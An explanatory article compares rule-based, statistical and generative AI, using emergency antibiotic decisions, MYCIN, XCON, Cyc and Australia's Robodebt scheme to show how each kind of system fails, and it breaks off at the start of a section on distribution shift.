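# Rule-based, statistical and generative AI: where each is reliable and how each fails

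## How do rule-based, statistical and generative systems differ?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with human intelligence, such as diagnosing an illness, recognising a face, planning a route or writing a letter. Engineers have built such systems in three main ways. A rule-based system, also called symbolic AI, derives its answers from rules and facts written by people. A statistical model is fitted to example data to produce one defined output, such as a class, a score or a number. A generative model is trained on broad data to produce open-ended output, such as text, images, code or actions carried out through other software. Tax software consists mostly of rules, a typical spam filter is a statistical model, and ChatGPT runs on a generative model.

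The choice between rule-based, statistical and generative systems matters most where a mistake can injure someone. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system as an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. An average error rate is not enough to judge such a system. Two diagnostic programs may each be wrong once in a hundred cases, but one always misses the same rare disease while the other makes errors at random. The programs differ in their failure profile, which is the pattern of a system's errors: when they occur, how they look, and whether anyone can notice and repair them.

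Three questions separate the kinds.

| | Where does the knowledge come from? | What fixes the correct output? | How large is the space of outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | People write it down | A written statement of the task | Usually small, and set by the rules |
| Statistical model | People choose the inputs, and fitting sets their weights | The recorded answers in the example data | One class or number per case |
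| Generative model | A very large body of text or images, then further training | No complete standard; the training text first, later people's ratings and automatic tests | Practically unlimited |

The middle question matters most for safety, because the answer determines what a tester can check the system against. In conventional engineering, each component has a written specification, which states what it must do precisely enough to check its behaviour. The National Academies point out that for a learned component, the set of training examples takes the place of this specification. Those examples give the right answer only for the cases they contain. When the output is open-ended, the right answer is hard to define even for those cases. For example, many different discharge letters could be acceptable for the same patient.

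### One decision made three ways

Emergency departments decide every day whether a feverish patient needs antibiotics immediately. Delay can kill a patient with a bacterial infection, and needless prescriptions promote antibiotic resistance.

Hospitals have a plain if-then rule for patients with neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils, often after chemotherapy. *Evaluation of colonization with multidrug-resistant microorganisms and the incidence of attributable infections*, a study of stem-cell transplant patients, gives the rule used at its hospital. If a patient has fewer than 500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood and either a single oral temperature of at least 38.3 °C or a temperature of at least 38 °C for an hour, then antibiotics start within the first hour.

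A program that applies such rules has a list of rules and a rule engine. The engine compares each rule's conditions with the facts it has stored. When all of a rule's conditions match, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and it repeats this until no rule adds anything new. Suppose a patient has a temperature of 38.4 °C and a neutrophil count of 300. One rule adds "fever", another adds "neutropenia", and a third combines the two and adds "antibiotics within the hour". Further rules can then choose the drug. The same hospital starts with a milder regimen in uncomplicated cases and goes straight to a carbapenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, for sepsis or a history of resistant bacteria.

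A person can read all of this, including the steps from the facts to the conclusion, and none of it was fitted to data. A doctor who thinks 500 is the wrong number can find it and dispute it. Doctors do set these cut-offs differently. *Evaluation of a Febrile Neutropenia Protocol Implemented at Triage* selected its patients with a cut-off of 1,000 neutrophils, and it counted as feverish anyone who had a temperature below 35.8 °C or had taken a fever-reducing drug before arriving.

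Most feverish patients have normal neutrophil counts. The decision is less clear-cut for them, and a risk score can help. Van de Maat, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a clinical decision rule to guide antibiotic prescription in children*, tested a statistical model called the Feverkidstool in eight Dutch emergency departments. It uses eleven inputs, including age, temperature, days of fever, oxygen level and C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), to estimate the child's risk of bacterial pneumonia as a percentage. People then added a rule that doctors should withhold antibiotics if the risk was 10% or less and use their own judgment if it was higher.

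Fitting works as follows. In logistic regression, a common method for such scores, the risk *p* depends on the inputs *x* through

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

where the *b*'s are weights. For every past patient the software computes a penalty, −log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A child who turned out to have an infection costs 0.1 if the model had put the risk at 90%, and 4.6 if it had put it at 1%. The software then adjusts the weights until the average penalty over all patients is as low as it can get. The word "average" has consequences. A kind of case that makes up one patient in ten thousand hardly moves the total, so the fit can be excellent while the model is useless for that patient.

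*Febrile infants risk score at triage (FIRST)* gives an example of learned weights. The study covered 1,002 feverish infants under three months old at a hospital in Singapore, of whom 224 had a serious bacterial infection. With other inputs equal, boys had 2.62 times the odds of such an infection that girls had, and a fever of two days or more multiplied the odds by 1.79. These factors multiply together, so if a girl with a shorter fever had a 10% risk, an otherwise identical boy with a longer fever would have a risk of about 34%. A person can read the weights and check the calculation, but the weights were estimated from the infants' data and don't explain why boys had higher odds.

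The Dutch trial suggests that a good score does not guarantee a good result. Among 999 children, the share who received antibiotics fell from 30% to 25%, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Treatment failures fell from 23% to 16%. In an exploratory analysis, prescriptions fell from 17% to 6% among children at low or intermediate risk, the group the rule applied to. This subgroup finding needs repeating because the doctors could not be blinded and many blood values were missing from the trial's first phase.

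The remaining option is to give the doctor's notes to a large language model, a generative model for text. Developers train such a model in two stages. First, they split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from those before it. The penalty is the one used above, −log of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers a hundred tokens long, compared with two for the if-then rule. In the second stage, developers train the model to follow instructions, using sample answers written by people, people's ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks where a program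 can check the result.

In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, the history and examination sections of emergency department notes and asked whether each adult patient needed antibiotics. On 1,000 visits with the hospital's usual mix of patients, the model's answers matched the hospital record in 82% or 83% of cases, depending on the wording of the instruction. A resident physician matched it in 78%. The model's higher score is only weak evidence that it did better. Only 172 of the 1,000 patients had received antibiotics, so a program that always answered "no" would also have scored 83%.

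Sensitivity, here the share of treated patients whom the model picked out, is more informative. It was 62% with the plainest instruction and 48% with a reworded one, compared with 56% for the physician. The change of wording alone made the model miss 24 more of the 172 treated patients. The study covered all kinds of visits, with or without fever, and measured performance against what doctors had prescribed, which is not always what the patient needed.

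In this third version a person can inspect the notes, the instruction and the answer. Everything between them is computed with billions of learned weights, none of which is labelled with anything like "male sex" or "days of fever". Newer models may well do better on the same notes, but the clinical evidence has lagged behind them. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* (Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence on language models in the field as early, consisting mostly of written test cases, retrospective comparisons and small pilots at single hospitals.

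### A short chronology

Rule-based and learning systems are about equally old. In 1955–56 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell and Simon later generalized the idea behind such programs as the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. If the hypothesis is right, intelligence depends on having the right symbols and procedures, both of which people can write.

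Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. It corrects the weights after each mistake. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of what perceptrons can compute. The standard example is that a perceptron cannot output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, and the threshold could not be negative, because the output must be "no" when both inputs are off. The two weights together would then also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron would wrongly output "yes" when both inputs are on. Networks with several layers do not have this limit. Interest in neural networks declined between the 1969 critique and 1986, when a practical way of training multilayer networks became widely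 known.

Expert systems, rule-based programs that held specialists' knowledge of one field, dominated commercial AI in the 1980s. MYCIN, an experimental expert system from the 1970s, had advised on antibiotics. The Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to configure computer orders, cutting a job that had taken up to 90 days to about 90 minutes. The boom ended as the rules proved expensive to collect and maintain.

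Researchers in speech recognition and translation then turned to statistics. Speech researchers stopped writing rules for how sounds form words and instead estimated the probabilities from recordings. Around 1990, a group at IBM did the same for translation, using the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. In 2012, a neural network with many layers, trained on graphics processors, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and this approach, called deep learning, spread to most perception tasks. Language models grew out of the same methods. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made them a mass product, and by 2026 their successors were writing software and operating other programs over long tasks.

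### DARPA's three waves

Many readers will know a different scheme from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which divides AI into three waves. The third wave in that scheme is not generative AI.

John Launchbury, then head of DARPA's information office, explained the scheme in a text the agency circulated (DARPA, 2017). The first wave is "handcrafted knowledge", with tax software, scheduling and chess programs as examples. These systems reason well from given facts but cope badly with the natural world. In DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless cars, no vehicle got further than eight miles along the roughly 150-mile course, partly because the vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. Five vehicles finished a year later, and Launchbury credits the change to machine learning and probabilistic methods. These methods belong to the second wave, statistical learning,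 which he calls "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". His example is a captioning system that labelled a picture "a young boy is holding a baseball bat", a mistake he thought no human would make.

The third wave was a research goal. Launchbury wanted systems that build explanatory models of what they perceive. Such a system would explain why a picture shows a cat by identifying ears, paws and fur, whereas a second-wave classifier can only show that "cat" had the highest probability. A model of how the hand moves when it writes a digit should also allow a system to learn from one or two examples instead of 50,000. On slides from October 2018, DARPA (2018) dated the first wave to the 1960s–1980s and the second from the 1990s onward, and marked the third as "emerging". A month earlier, DARPA (2018) had announced more than $2 billion for the programme, called AI Next, which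 aimed at "contextual adaptation".

The word "generative" can cause confusion here, because DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes the third wave as "generative contextual and explanatory models". It appears to use the word in its older technical sense, meaning a model of how the data are produced, such as the strokes that make up a digit. Matt Turek, deputy director of the same office, placed ChatGPT and similar systems in the second wave in an interview for DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* (2023). He said he had not yet seen a successful third-wave system, which for him would combine rules with statistics. Current language models can give reasons in words and learn a task from a few examples, so they seem to have some of the abilities Launchbury hoped for, but the reasons they state may not reflect the calculation that produced the answer.

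### Objections to the division

Turek classes ChatGPT as statistical, and generative models are statistical models. Training them minimises the same penalty used to fit a risk score, so a classification by mathematics would have two kinds, not three. The case for a third kind rests on the other two questions, the missing specification and the unlimited output, and it depends on how the model is used. Williams and colleagues reduced the model's output to yes or no, and for that purpose they could grade it like any classifier.

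The distinction between rule-based and statistical systems is also blurred. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, experts may draw the arrows while the probabilities come from data. Other programs learn the rules themselves. *Scoping review of clinical decision aids in the assessment and management* (Umana, Norman-Bruce and Waterfield, 2025) sorted 32 decision aids for feverish infants by origin: expert consensus, regression, recursive partitioning and machine learning. Recursive partitioning repeatedly splits the patients at the threshold that best separates the infected from the rest. It produced the American PECARN rule, which classes an infant as low risk if the urine test is negative, the neutrophil count is at most 4,000 per microlitre and the level of procalcitonin (another blood marker) is below 0.5 ng/ml. Without its history, the rule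 looks like one written by a committee. A committee did write a similar rule, Step by Step, and the two caught invasive infections at similar rates across validation studies, 89–100% for PECARN and 92–100% for Step by Step.

Historians and philosophers of the field also object to the word "paradigm". Thomas Kuhn used it for a framework that dominates a science until a revolution replaces it, and popular histories of AI often describe such a revolution, in which data-driven methods replaced symbolic ones. The chronology fits this account poorly. The perceptron is nearly as old as the Logic Theorist, work on neural networks continued through the years of symbolic dominance, and in 2017 Launchbury called first-wave technology still relevant, after it had done well in a DARPA contest to find software flaws. The approach that was supposedly replaced is also hard to identify. The philosopher John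 Haugeland named it "good old-fashioned AI" in 1985, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott later replied that no such thing had existed. It seems safer to read the dates as a record of where money and attention went, so "kind" is a better word here than "paradigm".

The division is still useful when applied to individual components to examine how each one fails. Consider a four-year-old on chemotherapy with a temperature of 38.4 °C and a neutrophil count of 200. The if-then rule flags her case. The Feverkidstool has no input for neutrophils or immune status, and the Dutch trial excluded children with immune deficiencies. The calculator would still produce a percentage from her other values, possibly a low one, and the number would not look odd. A language model may well respond to the word "chemotherapy" in her notes even if nobody planned for it, but under a slightly different instruction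 it may also write a polished paragraph in favour of waiting.

Suppose she took paracetamol in the car and arrives at 37.9 °C. The rule fails, as anyone reading it could predict, but adding a line about fever-reducing drugs fixes it. Fixing the score would take data on many children like her, and the language model has no such line to edit.

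## Why did rule-based systems fail outside the cases their authors foresaw?

Rule-based systems could be very good at the problems their authors had in mind. The best-documented example is MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s. It asked a doctor questions about a patient with a blood infection or meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain), then recommended antibiotics and doses.

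### How MYCIN reasoned, and how well

The rule engine in the fever example works forward from facts to conclusions. MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal, which is called backward chaining. Suppose the goal is to find out whether organism C is causing the infection, and one rule reads "if B, then suspect C". If the program has no value for B, B becomes the new goal, and the program searches for rules that conclude B. This continues until the program needs something no rule can supply, such as a laboratory result, and prompts the doctor for it. The answer then passes back up the chain of rules.

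*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN builders' book on the project, lists simplicity and focus as the main advantages of reasoning backward from a goal, since the program requests only facts that bear on that goal. To prevent silly questions, a few rules instead ran as soon as the doctor entered a relevant fact. When the doctor entered "male", for instance, one rule recorded that the patient was not pregnant. MYCIN considered a fixed list of 120 organisms, gathered evidence for and against them, and chose drugs to cover the likely ones.

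This advice was hard to test because specialists disagree about the right antibiotic. In two early studies of blood infections, experts approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, explains why the builders found this figure hard to interpret. The experts knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter, and nobody knew what score a human specialist would have received.

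The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), solved both problems. It used ten difficult meningitis cases chosen by a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program.

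| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases with no effective drug for a treatable infection, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (42.5–62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN, a system of a few hundred hand-written rules, beat the best member of a university's infectious disease faculty by only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows at most that it was about as good as the specialists. The study also shows how little the specialists agreed with one another. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, four of the eight evaluators had themselves prescribed the same drug, penicillin. The study measured approval by experts, and people had already turned each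 patient's case into a tidy summary.

The builders planned a trial on the hospital wards but never ran it, and they stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and a doctor could phone a colleague instead.

### The cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described how MYCIN handles a case outside its range. If someone tells the program that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely be dead long before the course ended. McCarthy added that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to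 do it.

MYCIN's rules worked as intended here, since its job was to match drugs to organisms and tetracycline does act against cholera bacteria. The program failed because of what it could not represent. McCarthy listed the things it could hold information about: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, he pointed out that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient. It also could not represent two processes happening at once, with the drug killing bacteria while the gut loses water. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program.

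Researchers understood Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user entered a bacterium that was not in its vocabulary, the program returned "unrecognized response". McCarthy once entered that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus. MYCIN accepted this, even though it had a rule that men are not pregnant, because nobody had written a rule linking amniotic fluid to pregnancy.

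The program stopped when a word was outside its vocabulary, but it carried on when familiar words were combined in an impossible or unforeseen way. Stopping is inconvenient but safe, since the doctor can see that something is wrong. The cholera advice gives no such warning, because it looks exactly like the advice in a case the authors had planned for.

Experts whom McCarthy asked disagreed about whether this ruled out selling MYCIN. Some would have sold it if somebody kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it didn't indicate when a case was outside the area it covered. The answer depends on who uses it. A doctor who has read the manual and knows about cholera would disregard the bad advice, but a less experienced doctor or an automatic drug dispenser might follow it. McCarthy suspected that programmers were too quick to assume that their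 users were idiots.

### Why nobody can list the exceptions

McCarthy called programs like MYCIN brittle, meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually failed to recognise their own limitations. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) treated brittleness as one of two major limits on building large software, along with the amount of human labour required.

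One explanation is that expert systems had only specialist knowledge, so they had nothing to fall back on when their rules did not fit a case. When a human specialist's detailed knowledge does not apply, the specialist can use more general knowledge, such as the facts in an encyclopedia, and then the common sense that an encyclopedia takes for granted. For example, a doctor who has never seen cholera still knows that someone losing litres of water needs water.

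For almost any rule about the everyday world, nobody can state in advance all the conditions under which it holds, so writing down the missing exceptions does not fully solve the problem. McCarthy had named this difficulty the qualification problem by 1980. For example, a hospital may have a rule that a feverish patient with neutropenia gets antibiotics within the hour. The rule holds unless a nurse has already given the first dose, the patient is allergic to the drug, the blood sample belongs to somebody else, or the patient has refused treatment. Some exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a refusal that may not count because the patient is delirious.

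Even if only 20 yes-or-no circumstances might matter, they form 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and no committee can review the right answer for each. Authors can shorten the work with a default that applies the rule unless there is a sign of something abnormal. But someone still has to decide which signs count as abnormal, and the system would have treated the cholera patient as a normal case if its authors had not thought to check for what made him different.

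Defaults also require non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel a conclusion already drawn. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, but it happens often in medicine, such as when a second test shows that the first was misleading. MYCIN avoided most of the problem by collecting evidence for and against each organism and deciding only at the end, which required a way to combine the evidence.

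### Rules that count the same evidence twice

Since few medical rules are certain, MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each. This number, between −1 and 1, stated how much the rule's condition should raise or lower belief in its conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the program combined them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

Two rules with factors of 0.4 and 0.6 combine to give 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. The first rule leaves 0.6 of the doubt, and the second removes 0.6 of what remains. The order of the rules does not matter, and the total never exceeds 1.

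Suppose one rule responds to a high white-cell count and the other to a high neutrophil count. Neutrophils usually make up most of the white cells, so the two rules may count one finding twice. If the second result adds no information, belief should stay at 0.6 or lower, but the program still raises it to 0.76. Ten rules with a factor of 0.4, all responding to the same finding, would raise it to 0.99.

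In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper from the 1980s that appeared online in 2013, Heckerman and Horvitz worked out what the method assumes by translating certainty factors into likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a ratio λ of at least 1, the certainty factor is (λ − 1)/λ, so a factor of 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of 1.67, and 0.6 corresponds to 2.5. Multiplying the ratios gives 4.17, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.76.

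Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The white-cell example doesn't meet this condition. If the probability of infection was 50% before the tests, it should be 71% after them, but double-counting gives 81%.

The same paper examined a common claim about rule-based systems, that authors can add or delete a rule without touching the others. Heckerman and Horvitz split this into two claims: that the program will still run after the change, and that the remaining rules will still be valid. The first is true. The second holds for rules that are certain, such as "parallel lines do not intersect", which stays true whatever anyone adds, but it rarely holds for uncertain ones.

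In one example, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, which is good evidence of a burglary. On the way home he hears a radio report of an earthquake, and he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. The alarm is now much weaker evidence of a burglary, so no fixed number for the strength of the rule "if alarm, then burglary" can be right both before and after the report.

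Heckerman and Horvitz concluded that rules with certainty factors are independent only in extremely simple situations, such as those with just two competing hypotheses, whereas MYCIN covered 120 organisms. In a companion paper, *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, they found the same hidden assumption of independence in INTERNIST-1, another medical program.

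MYCIN's builders had noticed much of this. *Major Lessons* says they deliberately wrote overlapping rules so that the program could still reach a conclusion when a patient lacked some test results. When all the results were in, nothing stopped the program from using related findings several times, so the builders had to compensate by hand, by merging related findings into one rule or lowering the certainty factors. They also showed that the exact values of these factors hardly mattered, and that experts needed only four or five grades of strength.

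This is a fair defence of MYCIN, whose advice was good despite the flaw, but the repair depended on somebody knowing which rules overlapped. Even the weak rules depended on one another. MYCIN ignored any hypothesis whose total was 0.2 or less. Two rules of 0.1 combine to 0.19, so adding a third weak rule could make MYCIN consider an organism it had been ignoring. Such effects became harder to foresee as a system gained more rules.

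### Getting knowledge in and keeping it current

MYCIN's developers called knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. Experts found it hard to state their rules in the abstract and much easier to criticise the program's answer to a specific case. A knowledge engineer, someone trained in the software, therefore ran cases, recorded the experts' objections and turned them into rules. The developers tried to remove this go-between and largely failed. They observed that experts had less time to spare as the subject grew more complex. When experts used different concepts, no tool could reconcile them, and the best solution the team found was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

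Special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task in XCON, the program that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. John McDermott describes how he built it, under its original name, R1, in *The Formative Years* (1981). The first version took three months of one person's work, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed, but five months later, with rules for special situations added, it had about 750.

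Digital then tested the program on the 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easily fixed. Ten concerned details finer than those the company's human configurers dealt with. The experts also expected the program to do better than people because it would not make mistakes through inattention. The program was a success when it went into service in 1980.

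XCON succeeded, but Digital kept changing its products, and each new part could make old rules wrong. After seven years, XCON had 6,200 rules. About half of them changed every year, and each change might disturb other rules. Digital began rewriting the whole program in a new rule language to make it easier to change. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum put the upkeep at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, speaking at the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018).

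Better design could reduce this burden. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a system that AT&T used to configure telephone equipment. Its developers mostly wrote product descriptions, in a restricted language that let the software detect many contradictions automatically. Getting a specification to the factory had taken seven to fourteen days, and with the new system it took the push of a button. But some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and people still had to enter each change in time. The contradiction checks could not catch a rule that was out of date but consistent with the others.

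### A wrong rule carried out exactly

An outdated or mistaken rule can harm many people, because the computer applies it identically to everyone who meets its conditions. This happened on a very large scale in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error.

A person's entitlement to these payments depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures from employers. Where recipients did not supply payslips or other proof, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as actual income.

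Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and bills her A$2,600 that she does not owe, even though its arithmetic is correct.

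The rule worked for people with steady earnings but failed for people with irregular work, who are heavily represented among welfare recipients. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found the scheme neither fair nor legal. It also found that the social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law, so the failure was foreseeable, unlike the cholera case. Staff had previously done more of the checking themselves, but the new process left recipients to prove they did not owe the money. The government eventually had to repay or cancel more than A$1.7 billion in debts raised against over 400,000 people.

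Testing the software against its specification would not have caught this error, because the specification itself was wrong. In safety-critical work, the same kind of error can kill people, as it did when flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX acted on a false sensor reading.

### Cyc, the attempted cure

Lenat and colleagues thought that a lack of general knowledge caused both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Expert systems failed outside their subject because they had no such knowledge to use, and they were slow to build because each started from nothing. The team thought a huge store of everyday facts, shared by many programs, could solve both problems. In 1985, at a research consortium in Texas, they were planning to spend a decade building one, called Cyc.

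Cyc's builders expected adding knowledge to get easier as the system grew, because people learn new things by comparing them with what they already know. Cyc kept its knowledge in frames, which are records with a labelled slot for each property. To add a new item, an author could copy the frame of a similar one and edit it.

The software would also propose additions by analogy. If it contained the comparison "treating a disease is like fighting a war", it could match bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons. If it found a military rule about sending in infiltrators but no medical counterpart, it could draft the medical rule for a person to review.

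One of the project's own examples suggests how much work lay ahead. An encyclopedia article said that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. Lenat's team found six things this might mean, including that the wings are small in absolute terms, small compared with those of other water birds, or small for the size of the bird. Each reading needed its own kind of slot. Readers settle on a meaning without noticing, but here a person had to decide that the article meant grebes' wings are smaller relative to their bodies than those of other water birds.

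Cyc was planned as a ten-year project, but Lenat worked on it for almost four decades, until his death in 2023. He moved it into a company, Cycorp, in the 1990s. Cyc grew to millions of hand-entered statements and had paying users, but it did not become the common foundation for other software that its founders had imagined.

At the 2018 meeting, Peter Friedland, a co-founder of the expert-system company IntelliCorp, described Lenat's strategy as staying small and surviving long enough to find out whether he was right. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, said that after 35 years the tools were getting better. Because Cycorp kept most of the system private, outsiders cannot tell how much of the original theory it confirmed. The programs that eventually gave usable answers to everyday questions learned their general knowledge from text, a method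 that produces errors of its own.

### Did the technology fail, or the companies?

By the early 1990s most of the expert-system companies had shrunk, changed their business or disappeared. The people who had run them spent much of the 2018 meeting arguing about whether brittleness and upkeep had caused this.

Several people gave technical reasons for the failures. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1987 he asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to the United States, and was told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Paul Harmon, who had published a newsletter on the industry, said that a knowledge base falls out of date within a year or two unless someone maintains it. Lenat thought the tools were too difficult for customers, who bought an advanced product, switched off the features they did not understand, and were left with too little to justify the cost.

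Others blamed the businesses. Feigenbaum said that the young companies could attract only second- or third-rate managers, and Denny Brown, formerly of Teknowledge, counted five chief executives at IntelliCorp alone. Brad Allen of Inference argued that early government money had misled the founders about demand, since the first buyers were research groups trying out a novelty. Feigenbaum said the companies also met strong resistance from the departments that ran corporations' main computers, whose managers feared anything that might bring their systems down. Harmon said there had never been a sufficient market, but Lenat and Friedland objected.

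Some good evidence supports the business explanation. Teknowledge wrote a program to spot car dealers heading for bankruptcy. Shortly before its release, one dealer failed and cost the client $8 million. When the program was run on the dealer's earlier accounts, it detected the trouble about a year ahead. So at least some expert systems did valuable work, and a company can fail even with a valuable product. Thomas Haigh, a historian at the meeting, compared the industry with relational databases, another difficult 1980s technology with academic roots, which produced billionaires. Friedland noted that large business software was also extremely hard to install, but buyers spent several times its price on consultants.

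The founders were recalling events from thirty years earlier, and they may find it easier to blame a chief executive than an idea they gave their careers to. Shadbolt (1989), writing in *Expert systems* while the industry was still active, discussed six landmark systems, four of which had never got beyond a prototype. Meanwhile, small systems were spreading through British industry. A typical one diagnosed faults in a particular machine with fewer than 100 rules and ran on an ordinary personal computer. Shadbolt quotes the Edinburgh researcher Alan Bundy, who had not expected such simple systems to solve so many commercial problems.

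The best clue is that many of the rule-based systems that survived used knowledge that was already written down. According to Harmon, several vendors of expert-system tools moved into "business rules", software that applies a company's written policies. The bank Wells Fargo at one point had a team of about 300 people working on them. Because the policies were already in a rulebook, nobody had to interview an expert about habits he could barely put into words. Tax software has the same advantage, since legislators write the rules. Bad management alone would not explain why so many of the surviving uses are ones in which the knowledge acquisition bottleneck hardly existed.

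Business failure better explains why the founders did not profit from the technology that survived. Feigenbaum remembered some employees of the database company Oracle attending one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided they could build the technique into their own product and did not need his industry. He suspected they went on to build it in. Rules became an ordinary component of other programs, and people stopped calling them AI.

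Rule-based systems are still in use. They help calculate taxes, enforce lending policies and guide people through standard procedures on their phones. Hospitals use them for drug warnings and for protocols such as the one for neutropenic fever, and doctors still consult DXplain, a diagnostic program from the 1980s with a hand-built knowledge base.

*Major Lessons* lists the conditions under which MYCIN's approach tends to work, and most of these uses meet several of them. The possible answers should come from a fixed list, and the program should work from a single snapshot of the facts rather than a changing situation. The subject should also be a "closed world", in which a limited vocabulary can describe every case that will come up. Tax law comes close to this because officials define its terms and decide what a taxpayer must report, while an emergency department is much less closed because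 nobody controls which patients arrive.

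## Why do trained models fail on data unlike what they learned from?

A statistical model gets its weights from past cases, so experts do not have to put their rules into words, the step that made expert systems so expensive. But the weights reflect the place and time those cases came from, and may not suit others.

### What training promises

Let *x* stand for what a model receives, such as an X-ray, and *y* for the right answer, such as "pneumonia". A hospital's patients follow some distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of every combination of the two. Training looks for a model *f* with a low expected loss,

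*R*(*f*) = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

where *L* is the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer and E is the average over patients drawn from *P*. Nobody can compute an average over all possible patients, so developers estimate it on a test set, a sample of cases they kept out of the training. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong, its true error rate very probably lies between 3.5% and 6.5%.

MYCIN's builders had no estimate this good. The estimate is valid even if nobody understands how the model works, but it is only an average and applies only to new patients from the same *P*. When patients come from a different distribution, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to hold, usually without any warning, as with the fever score for the child on chemotherapy.

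Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It helps to identify which part of the distribution has changed.

The mix of inputs, *P*(*x*), changes when a clinic examines patients with dark skin using a skin-cancer classifier trained mostly on pale skin. A given photograph still implies the same diagnosis, but the training data contained few photographs like it, and errors on those few barely affected the average error. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat it once the track had changed a little.

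When the flu season ends, the share of sick patients, *P*(*y*), falls, but flu looks the same in the people who still get it.

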